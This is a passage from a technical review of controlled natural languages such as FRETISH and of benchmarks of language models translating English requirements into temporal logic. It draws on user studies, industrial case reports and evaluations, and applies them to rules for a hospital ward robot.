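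A language meant for ward staff should be compared with plain English, which they would otherwise read, and not only with LTL. *On the Understandability of Semantic Constraints for Behavioral Software Architecture Compliance*, by Czepa, Tran and colleagues, reports the experiment that included English. In it, 190 computer science students read four rules about how the parts of a program may interact. One group read the rules in English, another in a language based on patterns, and another in a cause-and-effect language based on EPL. For each rule, the students decided whether each of four event logs obeyed it.

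| Language | Readers | Mean correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 65 | 73% | 56 minutes |
| Cause and effect | 64 | 77% | 54 minutes |
| Patterns | 61 | 79% | 52 minutes |

None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Czepa, Tran and colleagues conclude that the three are equally suitable, but not finding a difference doesn't prove that there is none. A randomly chosen reader of patterns scored higher than a randomly chosen reader of English 56% of the time, and lower 34% of the time. Structured language apparently didn't lower these readers' scores, and it may have raised them a little. This is a good reason for a project that needs formulas anyway to let stakeholders read the structured sentences, rather than keep a separate English version that might not match the formulas.

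The rules mostly used common patterns, such as response and precedence over the whole run. The scope "after … until", which gave writers much trouble, may be just as hard for readers. Czepa and Zdun (2019) also found reason for caution in *How Understandable Are Pattern-based Behavioral Constraints for Novice Software Designers?* They tested 116 participants on textual patterns and on the textual and graphical constraints of Declare, a language for business processes. Participants did slightly better with text than with diagrams, but the difference was not significant, and correctness was low overall. Czepa and Zdun concluded that such constraints seem hard for novice designers to understand without extra support.

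### Which English phrases readers get wrong

A symbol-by-symbol rendering is a poor substitute for a controlled language, so a test of a designed one is more useful here. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested HanforPL, a restricted English in which every sentence has an exact logical meaning. Most of their participants were computer scientists and requirements engineers, including people in the car industry. Each person read 17 kinds of sentence, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". For each sentence, they decided whether the behaviour shown in each of four timing diagrams complied. A computer determined the right answers from the formal meaning.

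After the researchers removed one person who had misunderstood the task, 36 remained. The 26 with no experience of the language got 75% of the answers right and the ten with some experience got 79%, but the difference was not significant. Guessing would give about 50%. Henkel and colleagues had deliberately included many borderline cases, so people would probably do better on typical requirements. However, every rule applied to the whole run, so participants had no scopes to interpret, and the letters R and S stood in for real events.

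A few phrases accounted for most of the errors. The table gives the results for questions whose answers depended on the point in the middle column.

| Phrase | Meaning in HanforPL | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also hold without R | 61–64% |
| "R holds after at most d seconds" | R holds permanently from then on | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most d seconds" | S need only hold for a while | 89–92% |
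| The same phrase, when S starts together with R | This complies, with no delay needed | 47–58% |
| "once R becomes satisfied", when R is true from the start | The rule isn't triggered | 11–17% |

"After at most d seconds" means different things in two of these rows. The designers of HanforPL introduced this inconsistency by accident and noticed it only while preparing the study. A fixed grammar evidently doesn't guarantee that the same words always mean the same thing. Henkel and colleagues propose adding "persistently" to sentences where the response has to last, and "immediately" where it can't wait.

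More than four in five readers assumed that a condition already true at the start had "become satisfied". FRETISH treats "upon" the same way, so it is probably closer to what readers expect on this point. But "within 2 ticks" in FRETISH includes the tick of the trigger, which may surprise them. About half of the readers in this study wanted the response to come after the trigger, so they might report a violation when a robot stops at the moment a person arrives. Such an error would waste some time but wouldn't hurt anyone.

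Correct answers were strongly correlated with experience of formal logic (0.65), but only weakly and non-significantly with experience of requirements engineering (0.23). Six participants had little or no training in logic, and only one of them answered correctly on each of the two questions about "as well". The others evidently thought that S must not hold without R. A robot would then break the rule "if a person is near, the robot stands still as well" by standing still in an empty corridor. Six people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they are the participants most like ward staff in their experience of logic, which mattered most.

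### One run or every run

The results from Vienna and Freiburg, where Henkel and colleagues work, are easier to reconcile with those from MIT once the tasks are written out. Let $L(\varphi)$ be the set of runs that satisfy a specification $\varphi$, and let $W$ be the set of runs that the stakeholder would accept. Henkel and colleagues, like Czepa, Tran and colleagues, showed people a run $\rho$ and asked whether

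$$\rho \in L(\varphi)$$

Siu and colleagues asked, in effect, whether

$$L(\varphi) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad L(\varphi) \subseteq W$$

where $W$ was the set of winning plans. To answer the question about one run, a reader compares the sentence with the run step by step. To answer the question about all runs, the reader has to find a run that nobody has shown them. One bad run is enough to reject the specification, but no number of good ones is enough to approve it. If a player can move in four directions or stay put, 30 steps allow $5^{30}$ sequences of moves, or nearly $10^{21}$.

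An older study of Z, which Siu and colleagues summarise, shows a similar drop within a single notation. Students on a specification course were right 89% of the time when recognising symbols, 79% when working out logical implications, and 63% when interpreting incomplete operations. But none of the experiments asked the same readers both to check a run and to approve a whole specification. The participants, the notations and the odds of guessing correctly also differed, so the gap between 79% in Vienna and 45% at MIT doesn't measure the effect of the task.

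Approving a rule is harder than checking a recording against it. Suppose the rule is "When a nurse enters the code, the drug cabinet shall unlock". A ward manager who sees a recording in which the cabinet stays locked after a nurse enters the code will immediately say that it breaks the rule. If she sees a recording in which the cabinet stands open all day, she will call this unacceptable, and may then realise that the rule allows it. With only the rule in front of her, she has to think of the open cabinet herself, however clear the wording is.

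Unlike the participants at MIT, who had just learned the rules of an invented game, she knows the ward and may remember the day somebody left the cabinet open. That experience will help her less with a learned controller, because she remembers how people go wrong, and a trained policy can fail in ways that no nurse or porter would.

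## Case reports from engineering projects

Case reports from engineering teams show how many real requirements a controlled language can express and which faults teams find in the process. These teams have months to work and colleagues to question, whereas participants in the reading and writing experiments had short tasks and little or no help.

### A robot that helps people dress

*Plenty to FRET About*, by four researchers at the University of Manchester, describes a robot that helps a person put on a garment, which involves close physical contact. The researchers started from 146 English requirements that colleagues had derived from an analysis of hazards, such as a person moving into the robot's path or the robot acting too late.

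A specialist in robot-assisted dressing first reviewed all 146 requirements and added background. Two researchers then wrote the FRETISH requirements over ten weeks and discussed unclear points with the specialist for about ten hours in total. The specialist checked every finished sentence against the intended behaviour, and a FRET expert checked its formalisation. The paper mentions no role for the people the robot would dress.

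Ten hours is about four minutes per requirement, not counting the specialist's checks, which is not long to establish what somebody means.

The researchers split some of the 146 requirements and merged others, which left 117 distinct FRETISH requirements. Under one English requirement, the robot had to track the person's position, warn them at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The researchers split it into three requirements, which changed the "and/or" to "and". The first required the robot to pause and remind the person to keep still whenever a collision threatened. It had the same FRETISH form as a requirement from another stage of dressing, so the researchers counted the two as one.

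Merging requirements can lose meaning. One requirement was that the robot listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the person speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which covers what happens once the robot has detected speech, so a robot that never listens could satisfy it. The researchers warn against treating requirements as equivalent just because their FRETISH matches.

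To write the requirements in FRETISH, the team also had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. For detecting possible collisions, "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The specialist based such figures on experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory. The figures make the requirements testable, but 0.9 allows the robot to miss up to one in ten possible collisions. Laboratory experience may also be less useful for judging what patients should have to accept than for judging what robots can do.

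### Gaps that survived two expert reviews

Of the 117 requirements, 82 use the timing "immediately" or "before". Two published examples show what such sentences can leave out:

| English requirement, in short | FRETISH version |
|---|---|
| Stop moving on losing track of the person | Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped |
| Finish dressing only once it is done correctly | Robot shall before dressing_complete satisfy correct_dressing_performed |

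The formula for the first sentence requires the robot to be still only at the tick when it loses track of the person. The robot may move again at the next tick, even if it still hasn't located the person. Another of the 117 requirements may close this gap. The rule for the ward arm had the same gap.

In the second sentence, "before" requires the response only once. After one correct dressing, the formula no longer limits when the robot may declare a dressing complete. This is harmless if each dressing is a separate run, but if a monitor treats a whole day as one run, a correct dressing at eight in the morning satisfies the requirement for every later patient that day.

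Both experts had reviewed these sentences. The researchers themselves conclude that a well-formed FRETISH requirement is no evidence that anybody has confirmed its meaning.

### Conflicts, and rules that are too easy to satisfy

The Manchester team also checked whether the requirements were realisable, meaning some robot could satisfy them all whatever the person and the surroundings did. The check found a conflict over spoken commands. One rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Two others required the robot to use more than one means of communication before confirming anything if the speech was incomplete or background noise was drowning it out. No robot can meet all these requirements when an ambiguous command is also incomplete. The researchers proposed a new wording and ran the check again, but they don't report the result.

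Several other groups of requirements were unrealisable at the first tick, which the team attributes to missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. The checker crashed on one group of safety requirements and timed out on two more. The team checked each category of requirement separately, so the checker could not have found a conflict between, say, a safety rule and a communication rule. The check also does not account for probabilities.

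A realisability check can reveal a fault even when the requirements pass. *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, by Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, describes 53 requirements for a NASA concept aircraft that takes off on rotors and cruises on wings. The team wrote them directly in FRETISH from diagrams, working part-time for eight months. An early set was realisable, but in the checker's example run the aircraft switched from flying on its wings to flying on its rotors in one step, skipping two intermediate modes. The requirements stated when the aircraft must change mode but not that it must otherwise stay in its current mode.

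Later the team added wind of up to 30 knots. The aircraft had to slow to a ground speed of 20 knots to finish its transition to rotor flight, and the team expected this to be impossible with a 30-knot tailwind. The checker showed that it was possible, because the aircraft could fly backwards through the air. After the team ruled out negative airspeed, the requirements became unrealisable, and they became realisable again only when the team reduced the maximum wind speed.

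These two discoveries are particularly relevant to learned policies because a controller in training, like the checker, can find behaviour that satisfies every stated rule but that no pilot would have considered. A ward manager could also judge an example run, since she can see that an aircraft is flying backwards without knowing formal logic. Pressburger and colleagues found these runs so useful that they added a feature to FRET to display them.

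### What the engine makers had left out

In other projects, much of the benefit came from the questions the researchers had to ask. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes work with an aerospace company on software that controls an aircraft engine. The company supplied 14 English requirements and 20 test cases. After at least ten monthly one-hour meetings, the researchers had 42 FRETISH requirements, made up of 14 close translations of the originals and 28 more detailed versions.

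One original requirement was that "control objectives" be met "under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands". The researchers first turned each phrase into a single true-or-false variable, which showed how little the sentence specified. They then got the details from test cases and meetings. A sensor fault meant a reading that was missing or too far from its normal value. "Tracking pilot commands" had a precise meaning in terms of thrust that the English wording did not convey. The company cared about exactly three control objectives, although the original introduced them with "e.g.". The original also omitted the conditions under which the requirement began and ceased to apply. The researchers admit that they misunderstood some of the text at first.

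None of the 14 close translations has a timing word, so by default each response has to hold only eventually. The sentences look right but require very little. One requirement is that the engine respect its operating limits, such as a maximum shaft speed, during a sensor fault. As translated, an engine could exceed the limit for an hour and still comply by returning below it for a moment. The team went on to write 28 detailed versions, all with an explicit "until".

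The company's engineers called FRET "very easy to use" and liked that it "forces you to think about the actual meaning". However, they already knew other formal tools, and their role was to review what the researchers had written.

### How many real requirements fit

In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) look back on the engine controller and three other projects: a lung ventilator, a rover that inspects hot spots, and a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory, Ádám, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues connected FRET to the in-house tool for checking industrial control programs (*From Natural Language Requirements to the Verification of Programmable Logic Controllers*). For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Controlled Natural Language Development and Evaluation for Automotive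 Requirements*, Kadiroglu and Abunaj (2026) designed a new controlled language for software requirements at the vehicle maker Volvo Group.

| Project | Share that fitted | What did not fit, or needed a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | 146 of 146 | Links between terms, such as "correct" implying "valid" |
| Engine controller | 42 of 42 | Statements about every sensor |
| Lung ventilator | 121 of 142 | 21 requirements; changes of mode were awkward |
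| Inspection rover | 28 of 28 | "Every" and "some", in seven requirements |
| Grasping arm | 20 of 20 | None reported |
| NASA concept aircraft | 53 of 53 | Named modes; rules that apply whenever a condition is true |
| CERN control programs | Not reported | "At the end of this cycle", before an extension |
| Volvo software | 166 of 198 | Diagnostic declarations, running totals, repeated steps |

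The most common gap in FRETISH is the lack of "every" and "some". A ward rule such as "every patient in the room must be out of reach before the arm moves" would need a separate variable for each patient, or one variable that stands for the whole condition.

One CERN rule could not be stated exactly in FRETISH until the language gained a new phrase. The rule says that if an operator's device is in manual mode and the control program requests automatic mode, the device should switch by the end of the current program cycle. The first FRETISH version had to use "eventually", which would have allowed the switch in any later cycle. FRET's developers then added the phrase "at the next occurrence of", which let the rule specify the end of the current cycle. Ádám and colleagues say that CERN's nine older sentence templates could express neither version. Their other published rule, on shutting down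 the power to a magnet when its cooling fails, consists almost entirely of variable names, brackets and logical symbols, apart from "shall always satisfy if … then". An exact controlled language therefore does not necessarily read like English.

The 100% figures overstate how much the language can express, because FRETISH lets an author put almost anything into a variable's name. One requirement said the dressing robot had to "respond appropriately" when it couldn't move a garment. In the FRETISH version, it must pause, notify the user and satisfy *appropriate_user_input_requested*. The sentence fits the grammar, but "appropriate" is as vague as before. Someone still has to decide what makes the variable true, and FRET cannot check that decision.

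The Volvo figure is more informative because Kadiroglu and Abunaj tested their language on requirements they had not used to design it, and kept a category for sentences too unclear to translate. They counted 140 requirements that fit one of the language's 19 sentence types, 26 that needed a combination, three that fit only in part, five that were ambiguous and 24 of a kind the language didn't cover. The first two groups make up 84% of the total. The thesis also reports 95% coverage, which excludes the 24 requirements the language was not designed for. The sample was not random, and the two students judged the fit themselves.

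The students who translated Volvo's requirements handled ambiguity in a way worth copying. Volvo's engineers often wrote "last known value", which could mean the last valid value, the last one received, the last one stored or the last one before shutdown. When the text didn't make clear which was meant, the students refused to translate the requirement. A tool that always returns a formula would have used one of these meanings without flagging the ambiguity.

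### When practitioners write or judge the sentences

Practitioners wrote the formal requirements in only one of these reports. Filipovikj and Seceleanu, in *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns*, asked five employees of the truck maker Scania to specify six requirements for a fuel gauge. They included a software architect, two development engineers and a requirements coach. None of the five had used property specification patterns before. They chose from five patterns in a tool that displayed a diagram and the resulting English sentence and formula.

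The Scania employees got 27 of the 30 answers right, each taking 21 to 30 minutes. The students in Vienna earned only about half of the marks for meaning, but the Scania task was much easier. The employees had received a tutorial containing the six requirements in advance, the requirements already named most of the signals, and a researcher sat in the room to answer questions. The researchers had also chosen requirements that could be specified within about an hour. This suggests that engineers can use a few patterns well when an expert is there to help.

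In one of the errors, a development engineer chose a timed pattern for two requirements that had no time limit. The pattern had a slot for a maximum response time, so the engineer made one up, whereas the specialist in the dressing project had some experience on which to base "30 seconds". Slots usefully prompt authors to supply missing details, but an author under pressure to complete the form may supply a detail that nobody wanted.

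Filipovikj and Seceleanu concluded that people without training in formal methods mainly had difficulty confirming that a specification described the behaviour they wanted. Three of the five respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they could easily choose the right pattern, and one did not feel confident using the tool.

The Volvo study shows how an error can pass such a review. Eleven practitioners, mostly developers, designers and testers, compared ten original requirements with their translations. On average they gave the translations 8.8 out of 10 for clarity, 8.7 for lack of ambiguity and 7.5 for preference over the original. One translation scored highest on all three measures, with 9.8 for clarity, but it was unsafe. The original listed two conditions as bullet points without stating whether both had to hold, and the translation joined them with "or". Two practitioners pointed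 this out, and one of them was sure it should have been "and".

On the ward, the equivalent would be a rule that the arm may move when

- no person is near
- the tray is level.

With "or" between the conditions, the arm could swing a level tray into a patient. Kadiroglu and Abunaj afterwards made it a rule to stop and ask whenever a list lacks its "and" or "or". Their survey suggests that asking stakeholders whether a sentence is clear does little to establish whether it is right, because the sentence with the wrong "or" was clear. Asking about a specific case, such as whether the arm may move when the tray is level and somebody is near, would be more likely to expose the mistake.

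The practitioners did not always prefer controlled language. When a translation turned a large table into repetitive sentences, its preference score fell to 4.6, although they still found it fairly clear. Ward rules that depend on several conditions may therefore be easier to check in a table.

### Who reports, and against what comparison

People who build or regularly use these languages wrote most of the reports. NASA staff who develop FRET wrote or co-wrote the reports on the concept aircraft and on CERN's programs. They also wrote *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020), which applies their own tools to a set of published problems. The engine study was, as far as its researchers knew, the first report on an industrial use of FRET from outside the development team, but one of those researchers, Marie Farrell, later helped to extend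 FRETISH with probabilities and co-wrote the dressing study. Such people have reason to publish projects that went well, and they know the language well enough to avoid its traps and find workarounds, which a hospital new to FRET would not.

None of the projects had a second team review the same requirements in ordinary English with equal care, so it is unclear which faults that would have found. A checklist of vague words would have caught "timely", and a careful reader with the engine's test cases might well have asked what counted as a sensor fault. The researchers credit the formalisation, but ten months of meetings could have exposed much of the same. A reader seems less likely to have discovered that the aircraft could meet its ground-speed limit by flying backwards. The case for exact languages is therefore strongest for faults that appear only when a computer works out what several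 rules allow together.

The reports also rarely record failures in a form others could use. The Manchester team did not count the points that needed clarification or how often clarification changed a formula. With these counts, a project could estimate how many misunderstandings remain. None of the teams had nurses, patients or other lay people write requirements on their own.

Running the system provides a further check on the requirements. In the rocket-stage project, the team built monitors from the FRETISH requirements and used them in simulation and on a physical test bed, which exposed errors in the requirements. Farrell and colleagues corrected the errors but don't say what they were. Monitors can also behave unexpectedly. In the NASA aircraft's simulator, a warning about wind above 30 knots stayed on after the wind had dropped, because the past-time formula checked whether the wind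 had *always* stayed within the limit. The team added a reset button.

### Projects with a learned component

The grasping arm's software was ordinary program code, so that project doesn't show how well FRETISH can state requirements for a trained network. The closest examples are aircraft that use cameras to steer along a runway or taxiway. In *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) collected requirements for two such systems, TaxiNet and a NASA project called R-RAV. They also analysed 770 requirements from missions and industrial projects that use AI components, and identified 14 recurring patterns. Most of the requirements they collected involved probabilities, which FRETISH could not express at the time.

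Some of the example requirements suit FRETISH better than others, because a FRETISH sentence describes one run of the system (a trace) at a time. One R-RAV requirement is that the network output an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, which FRETISH can state with "always". Another sets minimum accuracies on training and test data, which are properties of a network and a data set rather than of any run of the aircraft. A third is that small changes to the image should not disrupt the network's output, which involves comparing its outputs for two images. Adding probabilities to FRETISH would not be enough to express the last two.

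Under the TaxiNet requirements, the aircraft must never run off the sides of the runway, and it must stay within a set distance of the centre line 95% of the time. The 95% figure appears only in a separate note, and "of the time" can be read in at least two ways. The aircraft might have to stay within the limit for 95% of each journey, or throughout 95 journeys in 100. An aircraft that drifts too far for a few seconds on every journey could satisfy the first reading but not the second.

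*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies TaxiNet without using FRET. An industrial partner supplied the two safety properties. TaxiNet's 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement, and let the network's estimates take any value, whatever the aircraft's true position. They did not try to state in logic what a correct reading of an image would be. This approach lets people state the safety requirement in terms of the aircraft's position and analyse the network's errors separately.

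The case also shows why a rule about the network alone is not enough. TaxiNet's outputs are scaled to stay within the safe range, but the aircraft can still reach an error state because an estimate within that range can be wrong. A requirement like R-RAV's limit on angles would therefore hold at every tick even if the aircraft left the taxiway.

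## Benchmarks of language models translating English into temporal logic

A ward manager could describe her rule in her own words and have a language model write the formula. If the model were reliable, few people would have a reason to learn a restricted English such as FRETISH. Recent models usually get the logic of a short requirement right, but some of their errors leave out what a safety rule is meant to forbid. When a sentence has two readings, even a perfect translator has to guess which one the author meant.

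By December 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The models tested below are all older, some by more than two years, so these three would probably make fewer errors on the same sentences.

### How researchers score a translation

Suppose the reference formula for "whenever a person is near, the robot stands still" is $G(near \to still)$. Researchers can compare a model's formula with it in several ways. An exact match requires the same symbols in the same order. In an equivalence check, a program tests whether the two formulas are true of exactly the same traces. A trace check tests only whether the model's formula is true of a sample run that obeys the rule and false of one that breaks it. A person or another language model can also judge whether the two formulas mean the same thing.

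The table applies these methods to four possible answers. The run that satisfies the requirement is {near, still} followed by { } forever, and the run that violates it is {near} followed by { } forever.

| Model's formula | Exact match | Equivalence check | Trace check | Reliable judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G(\neg near \lor still)$, the same rule rewritten | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| $G(person\_near \to still)$, one proposition renamed | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
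| $G(near \to F\,still)$, a stop at any later time | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| $near \to still$, "always" left out | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

A score can depend a lot on how translations are graded. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) scored the same GPT-5.4 translations in two ways. The score was 21% when translations had to match the reference exactly, and 69% when a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, could also accept formulas with the same meaning.

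Language-model judges also differ in how often they agree with human experts. Aruta and colleagues compared six such judges with experts on 598 translations, chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 57%. GPT-5.4 often rejected harmless renamings, such as *patient_discharged* for *discharged*. GPT-5.4's own translations, produced with worked examples in the prompt, scored 86% when Llama judged them and 63% when GPT-5.4 did.

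The names of the measures don't show what is being measured either. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses "exact match" for formulas that two experts consider equivalent, and "binary accuracy" for identical strings. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) uses "binary accuracy" for the result of a check of meaning by a program.

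Strict matching also favours models that have learned a dataset's conventions. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues counted exact matches for translations into signal temporal logic (STL). GPT-4 scored 47% on one dataset and 23% on another, while a small LLaMA model they trained on each dataset scored 68% and 60%. In one of their examples, the reference formula writes two hours as 2 and a model's formula writes it as 120, and that difference alone is enough to fail an exact match. But the trained model's lead wasn't only due to notation. Annotators who didn't know which system wrote each formula preferred the trained model's formulas to GPT-4's about three to five times as often as the reverse.

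None of these percentages can be set beside another unless the sentences and the scoring were the same.

### Six models and fifteen requirements

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes the test closest to what a ward manager would do. The researchers gave six models 15 requirements from seven published software specifications, in their original wording. Each prompt included two worked examples and asked for a formula and a short explanation. The models had to choose the atomic propositions themselves. Each model attempted each requirement five separate times, and the researchers judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand.

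GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview (81%), Claude Opus 4.5 (75%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (73%), Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B (69%) and GPT 5-mini (63%). The best of these were leading models at the end of 2025.

Results varied much more between requirements than between models. The table shows seven of the 15 requirements, with the difficulty the researchers assigned to each in advance.

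| Requirement | Expected difficulty | Right on first attempt | Models right at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry a failed set-up until one of several stopping conditions | Hard | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| An ambiguous requirement with difficult timing | Hard | 97% | 6 of 6 |
| A requirement with many propositions | Hard | 87% | 6 of 6 |
| Check received messages and have errors corrected | Very hard | 67% | 6 of 6 |
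| Another requirement with difficult timing | Very hard | 47% | 5 of 6 |
| Only the user who started a call may talk; others may only listen | Hard | 27% | 3 of 6 |
| Manual override is allowed except under two conditions | Medium | 17% | 2 of 6 |

The last two requirements, which are about who may do what and when, account for about two-fifths of all the wrong formulas, although neither is long and their timing is simple.

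For the override rule, models tended to write the implication the wrong way round. A ward version would be "Manual control of the arm is allowed except while a patient is near". GPT 5-mini's formula for the original had the form

$$G(\neg near \to X\,manual\_allowed)$$

which requires the arm to allow manual control after any moment when nobody is near. It doesn't forbid manual control when a patient is near, which is the point of the rule. The missing part is $G(near \to \neg manual\_allowed)$. A controller that always allowed manual control would satisfy the model's formula perfectly.

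For the call rule, many formulas covered the person talking but not the listeners, or the reverse. In both cases the models left out a prohibition that the English states or clearly implies. The drug cabinet rule is different because its wording leaves open what happens without a code.

Across all the requirements, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement and 23 that could be true even when the requirement was broken. Only seven added an implication that was not in the requirement. Novices' mistakes in writing temporal logic also tended to allow too much.

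The scores may slightly understate how often the meaning was right, because Newcomb and Ochoa also counted some faults of style as errors, such as defining a proposition and not using it. Fifteen sentences is also a small sample, and without the two hardest the overall average would have been about eight points higher.

Unlike FRET, a model also doesn't always produce the same formula for the same sentence. Two GPT 5.2 translations of the same requirement had the same structure only 37% of the time, although the different versions were often equivalent. An engineer who reruns the translation after a small edit may therefore have to check a formula that looks completely new.

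### Tying words to a particular system

A formula is of no use to a robot until its propositions refer to things in the robot's software. English and colleagues built a benchmark to test this separately. It has three settings (a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue), each with a fixed list of actions and objects. The benchmark divides translation into stages:

1. Find the phrases that describe basic facts or actions, and replace them with placeholders, as in "prop_1 until prop_2".
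2. Translate the sentence with placeholders into logic.
3. Match each placeholder to an entry in the system's list, which researchers call grounding.

When the researchers supplied the correct placeholders, a small T5 model trained for this kind of translation scored 100% in all three settings. The sentences came from only 43 templates, so the logic varied little. A complete system that used the same model and had to perform all three stages scored 60% for traffic lights, 54% for search and rescue and 46% for the warehouse. GPT models from 2023 to 2025, the newest of which was GPT-4.1-mini, did the grounding.

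Even these figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because they are almost identical to its results on a trace check with one good and one bad run, which a wrong formula can pass. In the warehouse, no GPT model correctly matched every phrase in a sentence more than 13% of the time. Either many of the formulas that passed named the wrong object, or the two measures use different criteria for success.

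The benchmark makes grounding unusually hard by generating odd synonyms. One sentence calls the warehouse software's *bench* a "long chair", and another calls its *wine_glass* a "glass for alcoholic beverage". Hospital staff would use more natural words, but they would also say "the trolley" when the software lists four trolleys. A data dictionary would help, but a fixed grammar alone would not, since EARS and FRETISH both let requirement writers name things freely.

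### Translation through an intermediate language

Instead of asking for the formula in one go, a tool can have the model write a structured description first and let an ordinary program turn that into logic. Ma and colleagues built such a tool, REQ2LTL. Its intermediate language, OnionL, represents a requirement as a tree. For the rule "In ward mode, if the battery is below 20%, the robot eventually docks", it works roughly like this:

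1. The model finds the scope, "in ward mode", and separates it from the rest. The method puts "always" at the top of the tree and makes the mode a condition.
2. The model splits the rest into the battery condition and the response.
3. In the response, it finds "eventually" and places it above "the robot docks".
4. When nothing is left to split, it rewrites each basic statement in a fixed form, such as *battery* < 20.
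5. A program checks the tree, for example that "eventually" has exactly one part beneath it and "implies" has two.
6. Fixed rules turn the tree into $G(ward\_mode \to (battery < 20 \to F\,docked))$.

The language model is used only in the first four steps. A given finished tree always produces the same formula, as in FRET.

Ma and colleagues tested the tool on 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems. The requirements averaged about 44 words and symbols, compared with 15 in common academic benchmarks, and 63% had nested conditions. All results in this table are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

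| Method | Correct, out of 112 |
|---|---|
| A single request for the formula, without examples | 49 |
| REQ2LTL without the intermediate language | 73 |
| REQ2LTL with the intermediate language, but all in one prompt | 66 |
| REQ2LTL without the checks on the tree | 95 |
| Full REQ2LTL | 99 |

With DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o, the score rose from 35% for the single request to 87% for the full tool.

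The increase from 49% to 99% exaggerates what the intermediate language contributed, because the full tool also has examples and more detailed instructions. A better comparison is between 73% and 99%. Even this gain wasn't due to the language alone, because GPT-4o did a little worse when it had to write the whole tree at once than when it used no tree. It did better when it had a structure to fill in and filled it in step by step.

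GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also don't reason at length before answering unless prompted to. Newer models often reason this way by default and may already break a sentence into parts, so the tool might help them less. On short academic sentences, the tool brought no clear gain even with GPT-4o, scoring 95–97% against 96–97% for an older method.

### What counts as an error

Some of the errors that Ma and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o are debatable. One requirement says that while a navigation system uses two modules, its output angle shall be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to one module or regains its GPS signal. With *exception* standing for either of those events, the two formulas were, in short:

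| Source | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reference | $G(dual \to (average\;U\;exception))$ |
| GPT-4o | $G((dual \land \neg exception) \to average)$ |

The reference formula uses the strong "until", which requires one of the exceptions to happen eventually. A spacecraft that used both modules correctly for an entire mission but never regained GPS would violate it. GPT-4o's formula allows that mission, which seems closer to the English.

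Another requirement is that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four options. The reference translation allows this to happen eventually, so GPT-4o's version, which requires it immediately, counted as an error. Practitioners in Fischbach and colleagues' survey disagreed about this kind of timing.

Aerospace engineers helped write the reference translations and may have had good reasons for them, but any such reasons come from the project rather than the English sentence. The prompts for REQ2LTL included examples of common patterns in industrial requirements. Part of the gain may come from teaching the model these conventions, which would be useful to an engineering team but is different from improving its understanding of English.

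An intermediate language reliably prevents some errors. All the formulas from the full tool were grammatical, compared with 89% from the single request to GPT-4o. The method adds the outer "always" by default, so the model can't omit it, a common mistake among students writing LTL. Splitting a long sentence in stages also keeps each condition in the clause it belongs to.

But checking the tree doesn't establish that it matches what the author meant. If the model puts "eventually" where the author meant "immediately", the tree is still valid, and the rules turn it into the wrong formula. Ma and colleagues attribute all 13 of the full tool's remaining errors to ambiguity or missing context. In one, a spacecraft had to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". The model wrote "eventually", but the engineers wanted the next time step.

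### Where the figure of 18 to 43% comes from

FRET's developers make a similar case for FRETISH. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* reports that structured intermediate representations can raise the correctness of translation by 18–43% over direct translation, citing *InterTrans* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024). *InterTrans* is about translating programs between programming languages, and involves no requirements, temporal logic or controlled language.

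InterTrans uses an idea from the translation of human languages, which is to translate through an intermediate language. To turn a Python program into Java, it first tries a direct translation. If the result fails a set of tests, it tries going through Rust, C++ or another language until some route produces a program that passes. Macedo and colleagues tested it on 4,926 translation problems with Code Llama, Magicoder and StarCoder2, three open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The share of problems solved was 18.3 to 43.3 percentage points higher than with ten attempts at direct translation.

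This is weak evidence for FRETISH. Translating through Rust helps because it gives the model another chance and tests show when it has succeeded, not because Rust is more restricted or less ambiguous than Python. With at most three steps and the five intermediate languages in the paper's example, there are 21 routes from Python to Java. A ward manager's sentence comes with no tests for identifying the right formula among 21 candidates.

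The FRET developers also mention a project of their own in which translating ambiguous requirements into FRETISH and then into logic was significantly more accurate than translating them directly into logic. They don't give figures, name the model, or describe how they judged accuracy. This agrees with the REQ2LTL results, which are better evidence, but neither shows how much a model gains from FRETISH in particular.

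### Sentences with more than one reading

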